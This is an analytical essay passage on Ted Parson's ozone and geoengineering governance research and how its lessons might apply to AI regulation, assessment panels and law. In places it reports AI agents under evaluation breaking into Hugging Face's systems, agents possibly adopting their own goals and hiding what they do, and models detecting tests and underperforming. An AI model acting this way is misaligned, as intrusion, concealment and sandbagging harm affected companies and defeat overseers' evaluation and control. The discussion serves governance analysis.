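- **Helping a negotiation.** The parties hold back while they look for an agreement that benefits them all.

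They conclude that a moratorium on climate engineering could serve mainly to manage risk or mainly to help a negotiation. The choice affects when the moratorium should start, what it should cover and what would end it.

Parson has favoured stopping large solar geoengineering interventions while letting small experiments continue. In 2013 he and the physicist David Keith proposed a moratorium on projects above one size threshold and allowing research below a second, much smaller one, according to Harvard's engineering school, SEAS. Governments could then learn about the technology before it acquired powerful supporters. He has also argued against a proposed "non-use agreement", under which governments would renounce large-scale solar geoengineering, refuse to fund research on it and ban outdoor experiments. Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) argue that this would deprive future policy-makers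 of knowledge they might need.

An article in Just Security objects that a moratorium on deployment might restrain only the countries and scientists already inclined to behave responsibly, and that it would be difficult to undo. In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a non-binding invitation to governments that explicitly allowed some small studies. The article uses this case to show that people tend to remember such decisions as stricter than they were. If so, controls that are adjustable on paper may be hard to loosen in practice, which is also a problem for Parson's broader proposal.

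Experts also disagree about how much they already know. In a 2025 blog post, *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger*, Parson wrote that the side effects of solar geoengineering are well understood and small compared with the climate harms it would avoid. The climate scientist Alan Robock (2025) agreed with the rest of the post but rejected this claim, replying that researchers are still trying to quantify the risks.

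### What Parson says about AI

Parson turned to AI through a project at UCLA's law school, which he led with his colleague Richard Re. The Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, gave $1.5 million for work on the social and legal changes that AI might bring (UCLA Law, *The Science of Solid Policy*). In March 2019, Parson and Re launched AI PULSE, a website that published papers from a workshop held the year before (UCLA Law, 2019).

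In an interview that month, Parson said he had always been interested in what makes technologies change and how societies can limit their harms, and called this "the bridge to thinking about AI". He also said AI was unlike any other technology he had thought about, because "nobody knows what it is". The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) published the interview as *UCLA professor & co-organizer talks first Summer Institute* (2019).

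Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, their introduction to the AI PULSE papers, give three reasons why AI is likely to be harder to govern than other fast-moving and controversial technologies:

- **It is weakly defined.** AI covers many methods with blurred boundaries, so it is difficult to say what a law or regulator should cover.
- **It is foundational.** Like electricity or the steam engine, it could transform many other technologies and fields of research.
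- **It is opaque.** Even experts struggle to understand how many of the leading systems work.

Parson had made the first point in 2016, and the other two make the problem harder. If AI speeds up research in many fields, regulators will face more new risks at once. AI's opacity also removes an advantage that scientists had with ozone, where they could write down the reactions that did the damage and test each one.

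The four co-authors also thought that researchers were neglecting an important range of AI's effects. Most studied immediate problems, such as biased algorithms and threats to privacy, while a smaller group studied superintelligent AI that might threaten human survival. AI PULSE concentrated on the cases in between, in which AI remains largely under human control but operates on a much larger scale than any present decision-maker. Such AI might take over functions of government, for example, or give companies and politicians much stronger ways to influence people.

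They recommend studying such effects by looking at decisions, such as whether to develop a system, how to train and test it, and where to use it. Researchers should then ask who makes each decision, what they want, what they can do and how they expect others to respond. In 2019 some leading AI companies were rich enough to pay for research far from any product, and they competed for scarce researchers who had ambitions of their own. Chinese companies worked under varying degrees of government influence, and one major developer was a non-profit. A theory that assumed every developer only wanted to maximise profit would therefore leave out many of the influences on their decisions.

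This approach resembles Parson's work on ozone, where he explained companies' cooperation by what they stood to gain or lose. It may also make the difficulty of defining AI more manageable, because a regulator without an exact definition can still identify a company's decision to release a particular system.

Parson explores this middle range in *Max* (Parson, 2020), a thought experiment about an AI, named Max, that runs an entire economy. Critics of central planning, notably Friedrich Hayek, had argued that planners could never gather and process enough information to match a market. Parson gives Max unlimited computing power and asks what difficulties would remain. If Max told everyone how much to produce, people would still have reasons to evade their orders or hide information, however good the computer was. Parson prefers a version in which markets continue and Max adds taxes and subsidies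 to their prices. The price of coal, for instance, would include the cost of the damage from burning it.

Even in this version, Max would need enormous amounts of data about people's lives, and someone would have to define the social welfare it was meant to promote. It is also unclear how much democratic control citizens could keep over the system. The exercise is a good example of the disciplined speculation Parson recommended in 2016, because he states his assumptions and works through what follows. However, he assumes unlimited computing power, which sets aside the question of whether anyone could build Max.

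### How direct is the link from ozone to AI?

Parson's AI writing connects to his ozone research mainly through the 2016 article, which cites his ozone book. The 2019 introduction to the AI PULSE papers cites that article when it applies the knowledge-control dilemma to AI, but it does not discuss ozone. One paper in the collection draws lessons for AI from the earlier controversy over genetically modified crops.

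Parson comes closer to a comparison when he writes about climate change. He co-organised a summer institute on AI and society in Edmonton in July 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019) note that AI and climate change both combine fast and slow processes, but that scientists understand the climate's long-term behaviour much better. They also say that the study of AI's effects has no settled body of knowledge on which to build an expert community. The ozone assessments could draw on such a community, though the three organisers don't make that comparison.

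One working group at the institute reached a conclusion that bears on embedded precaution. It argued that checklists suit aviation, where people know the main risks and how they arise, but that AI developers do not yet have this knowledge, so a company could complete a safety checklist and still miss the real danger.

Parson does not appear to have published a direct comparison between ozone and AI. He discussed AI in 2021 on the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You. The second episode's summary covers regulation, the long-term consequences of AI and his work at PULSE, but not ozone. His recent publications are mostly about reflecting sunlight, including a long review, Parson and Keith (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering*, and a February 2026 Legal Planet post about a meeting in Chile. He discussed the Montreal Protocol's lessons for global warming with MIT Technology Review, according to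 UCLA Institute of the Environment and Sustainability's *Ted Parson in MIT Technology Review*.

The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the social effects of technology, devoted a podcast episode, *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), to what the ozone treaty could teach people about AI. According to the episode's description, all 198 members of the United Nations agreed in Montreal two years after scientists discovered the ozone hole, but most countries joined only later. A lesson for AI based on this account would leave out most of what Parson thinks made the treaty work.

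## Which ozone lessons hold for AI, and where do they fail?

Parson has written about ozone and AI separately, so applying his ozone lessons to AI means inferring what he would conclude. Three of the lessons are specific enough to test: an authoritative scientific assessment can end an argument, companies will lend their experts under certain conditions, and binding limits push companies to develop technology they lack.

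### Have the AI panels settled anything?

Two international bodies now assess AI for governments. The older one, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report. It published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to a British government page, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the report's advisory panel represents 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, and its writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

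The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in August 2025. Bengio is one of its two chairs, and its 40 members include two from the United States and two from China. It published a preliminary report in July 2026.

Like the 1986 ozone assessment, both bodies draw on experts from countries that disagree about regulation. But in Parson's account, the 1986 assessment mattered because it discredited the claim that CFC production could safely grow without limit. The nearest equivalent for AI is the claim that developers will be able to control much more capable systems, and neither body has settled it. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the 2025 safety report said that some experts find a loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly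 unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This may have been a fair description of the field, but a government that opposes controls can cite the experts who find a loss of control implausible.

The UN panel came closer in September 2026, when it published a brief on an incident that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The incident makes it hard to argue that such behaviour happens only in contrived experiments.

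That claim is narrower than the one policy depends on. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and it says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. It also raises a more serious possibility, that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. A company could accept the first explanation, improve its security and see no reason to limit what its models can do. The situation resembles the one in 1987, when everyone accepted that the Antarctic ozone hole existed but scientists still disagreed about its cause.

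The UN panel's authority is also in dispute. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel presented a broad consensus when its mandate was to document disagreement as well. They add that the panel warns about developers testing their own models but relies heavily on developers' evidence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The panel also has less time for review than the IPCC, because it has to report every year while the IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment.

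Like TEAP, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not need governments to approve its text line by line. The panel says the UN does not review its findings either. Parson thought this kind of freedom helped TEAP to be candid. But the 1986 assessment could present a single view because the evidence supported one. An AI panel that played down real disagreements would not gain the same authority.

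### What AI has in place of ozone loss

AI researchers mostly measure what models can do. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. One study the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. These figures track how fast the technology is improving but don't show how much harm it will do, as ozone measurements eventually did for CFCs.

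Tests of AI models are also becoming less reliable. Models sometimes memorise published answers, and they now score so well on many tests that the results no longer show which model is better. Some models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Ozone records had faults too, but the Ozone Trends Panel could correct data from a failing satellite instrument because other instruments had measured the same ozone. In AI, the companies being evaluated design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share.

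The Montreal Protocol, however, limited the production and use of listed chemicals, which officials could count in tonnes, rather than ozone loss itself. AI's closest equivalent to a tonne of CFCs is the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Both laws use training computation to decide which developers have duties, but neither caps it. A cap would also be less stable than a limit on CFCs, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, whereas a tonne of a given CFC always contains the same amount of chlorine.

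### Could AI have a panel like TEAP?

Parson's three conditions for a successful technology panel were a hard but focused problem, members with overlapping expertise and diverging interests, and a strong private interest in the work without too much rivalry over its results. He has not applied them to AI, but some AI problems seem to meet them fairly well.

One problem a joint panel could take on is the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The panel could work out how to protect weights against a well-funded intelligence service, how soon developers could do it and at what cost. Most companies could not solve this problem alone, because the weak point may be a chip, a cloud provider, a supplier's software or an employee, but it is narrow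 enough that the organisers would know whom to invite.

Developers on the panel would have to pay for better protection, while cloud and security companies would hope to sell it. If a security company exaggerated what its product could do, competitors and likely customers on the panel could challenge the claim. Every developer that keeps its weights private also has a strong reason to take part, since theft would give away its main asset. Few customers choose a model because its weights are well guarded, so rivalry over the results should be manageable.

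Secrecy would be harder to manage on a panel about protecting model weights. Members would have to discuss weaknesses in their defences, and some of the most likely thieves are governments. American and Chinese engineers could hardly do this together, so the panel, unlike TEAP, would probably have to stay within one group of allies. It also wouldn't address developers who publish their weights.

The third condition probably rules out a similar panel on how to train the most advanced models. A better training method could give one company a decisive advantage, as could a better gas turbine or solar cell, technologies that Parson left out of his climate proposal. Developers might share work that only makes models safer, but much safety work has commercial value. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

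AI users also differ from CFC users. Engineers who cleaned circuit boards with CFCs wanted clean boards and had no attachment to CFCs. AI customers want capability, and some of the danger comes from that same capability. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help defenders or attackers. If the harm comes from a defect, such as a tendency to ignore instructions, developers can look for a model without it. But if the harm comes from the ability itself, a substitute that removed the danger would also remove what customers are paying for. Companies that use AI therefore have less reason to support limits on it than companies that used CFCs did, since the latter wanted alternatives to succeed.

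### What outside assessors can see

TEAP's members could challenge a company's claims because they knew the technology from their own work. Outside assessors of AI depend much more on what the company tells them. According to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they define that level themselves, with no standard evaluation or outside verification. The panel concludes that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance that a model is safe depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

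Better methods will not help assessors who lack the access to use them. Researchers have trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its output is honest. When a model's weights are private, an outsider could use such a classifier only if the developer granted access to that activity.

One remedy would be to include engineers from rival developers, who would have the kind of expertise TEAP had. But the company under review would then have to reveal its methods to its competitors, and Parson's third condition suggests it would withhold information.

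### Do current laws force technology?

Recent AI laws give companies more duties than they had when Parson began writing about AI, but few of these duties require a particular safety result. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the California and New York laws, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audits, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the EU's new powers.

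| Law | Disclosure | Outside checks | Required safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | No annual audit | None set by the state |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No annual audit | None set by the state |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audits from 2028 | None set by the state |
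| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Technical documentation; reports of serious incidents | The European Commission can evaluate models | Developers of the riskiest models must reduce systemic risks and secure the models, but to no fixed level |

The 1987 treaty let companies choose how to halve their CFC use, and officials could check the result from production figures. None of the AI laws contains a comparable target. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but each company writes its own. A company could therefore meet every disclosure deadline while its models became more dangerous.

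The EU law goes furthest because it requires some developers to reduce risks as well as report them. The Commission can keep a model off the market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But even this law doesn't demand what companies can't already do. It requires providers to mark AI-generated content by methods that are reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art. A technology-forcing law would set the level of reliability first and leave companies to work out how to meet it.

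On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode about ozone, the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon described how the American Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several pollutants from new cars by 90 percent. This would take an engineering breakthrough, and company leaders said it was impossible, but they managed it a little late with the help of the catalytic converter. An AI law could similarly require a model to withstand a set proportion of attempts to misuse it. Regulators would need their own tests that developers could not prepare for, much as they can measure a car's exhaust without relying on the carmaker.

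The AI laws could matter more than their present text suggests. The 1987 limits were fairly weak too, and companies moved ahead of them largely because they expected tighter ones. Disclosure and audits could create a similar expectation if they showed that safeguards were falling short. Companies would also need some idea of what future rules would require. In June 2026, as Tucker and colleagues recount, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Officials lifted the order after 18 days, again at their own discretion. The episode showed that a government can stop a model quickly, but such an order gives engineers no standard to work towards.

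### The case for soft law

Some legal scholars doubt that binding rules can keep up with AI. The law professor Gary Marchant makes this argument in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and recommends relying at first on soft law, which means standards, codes of conduct and other commitments that governments cannot directly enforce. Parson's AI PULSE project published the paper, though that does not mean Parson shares Marchant's view.

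Parson argues that AI spreads across many industries and agencies, and that some of its risks, such as mass unemployment, fall outside any regulator's remit. It also develops faster than regulators can write rules, and governments fear losing ground to other countries if they regulate first. Organisations can adopt and revise voluntary standards quickly, try several versions at once and apply them across borders.

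Marchant acknowledges that responsible companies may comply with a code while irresponsible ones ignore it, and that vague promises can make it look as if someone is dealing with a problem when nobody is. He suggests enforcing codes indirectly. Insurers could refuse to cover companies that lack a risk-management programme, funders could attach conditions to grants, and the US Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that publicly adopted a code and then broke it. Courts could also treat a recognised standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. He and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a committee to coordinate the many overlapping codes.

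Marchant expected no comprehensive regulation of AI "for some time", barring a disaster. This was a good forecast for the United States, where the main rules still come from individual states, but the EU passed a broad AI law five years later. He also predicted that some soft law would "harden" into regulation. California's SB 53 is a good example, since it required safety frameworks that leading developers had already published voluntarily.

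The ozone case supports part of his argument. TEAP only gave advice, and it worked faster and in more detail than legislators could have. But it depended on the threat of binding cuts to attract good people. This suggests that voluntary standards can fill in the technical detail of AI rules, but are unlikely to produce costly changes unless companies also expect the law to tighten. Marchant's insurers and courts might supply some of that pressure, though mostly for harms traceable to a particular company.

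### How others use the ozone comparison

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the hosts of the Center for Humane Technology episode, use ozone to argue against the idea that an AI race is inevitable. They say that CFC makers also feared losing business to foreign competitors, and that an agreement among governments changed the rules for all of them. They do not claim to know what an AI agreement would contain, but they think governments could start with a modest framework and strengthen it, because the Montreal Protocol also grew stronger over time.

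This is the best part of their case, and it fits Parson's account of how the treaty developed. Solomon makes the same point on the episode, although she describes the 1987 agreement as only a freeze on production, without the 50 percent cut.

Solomon thinks people act on an environmental problem when it is personal and perceptible and has practical solutions. The Center for Humane Technology's *From Ozone to AI* presents this as a lesson for AI, and the hosts suggest that AI companions could make the danger feel personal. Solomon is more doubtful. She says CFCs were not profitable enough for chemical companies to fight very hard to keep them, whereas AI companies are thinking about enormous amounts of money. She expects that much stronger public pressure would be needed.

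Solomon also suggests asking how hard a mistake would be to undo. CFCs stay in the air for decades, which was a good reason to act early. The same reasoning applies well to a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. It applies less well to a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off.

Other advocates want to copy more of the treaty's design. One proposal would turn capability tests into legal thresholds, so that a developer could not release a model that crossed a dangerous level. Its supporters argue that Montreal succeeded because scientists gave politicians something specific to measure. Thresholds have a real advantage, since a regulator would have to define only the test and not AI as a whole. The exact level would not need scientific proof either, since the 50 percent cut in CFCs was a political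 compromise. But a developer would want its model to stay below the threshold, and a model that recognised the test might underperform. Regulators would also have to keep replacing tests as models outgrew them.

A related proposal would make it costly for countries to stay out of an AI treaty, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined. A few countries could do this by withholding chips or computing power from outsiders. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15 percent is in China, and single companies dominate several steps in making advanced chips. But the United States and China would first have to accept limits on themselves.

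AI's military value makes that much harder than it was for CFCs, because a government that gave up CFCs did not have to fear that a rival would gain a decisive military advantage by keeping them. The AI panels offer little help with this problem. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, points out that the UN panel does not assess military uses.

Negotiators would also have to agree on what to limit. The 1987 treaty could list five CFCs and three halons by name, but Parson and colleagues warned that AI's blurred boundaries make it hard to say what a regulator should cover. Official definitions also keep changing. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares definitions from the OECD, the EU and the UN panel since 2019 and finds that they increasingly leave out the people who design and build the systems. If so, a treaty based on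 the latest wording might leave unclear who has to comply.

Governments could borrow particular functions from several institutions instead of searching for a perfect precedent. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) takes this approach with civil aviation, nuclear energy, climate science, particle physics and finance, though it has no chapter on ozone. Microsoft's preferences are not neutral, since it would be subject to many of the rules it discusses. Still, the approach suits the ozone treaty, because governments could adopt the treaty's regular expert reviews and its rules for tightening limits without treating AI as something to phase out.
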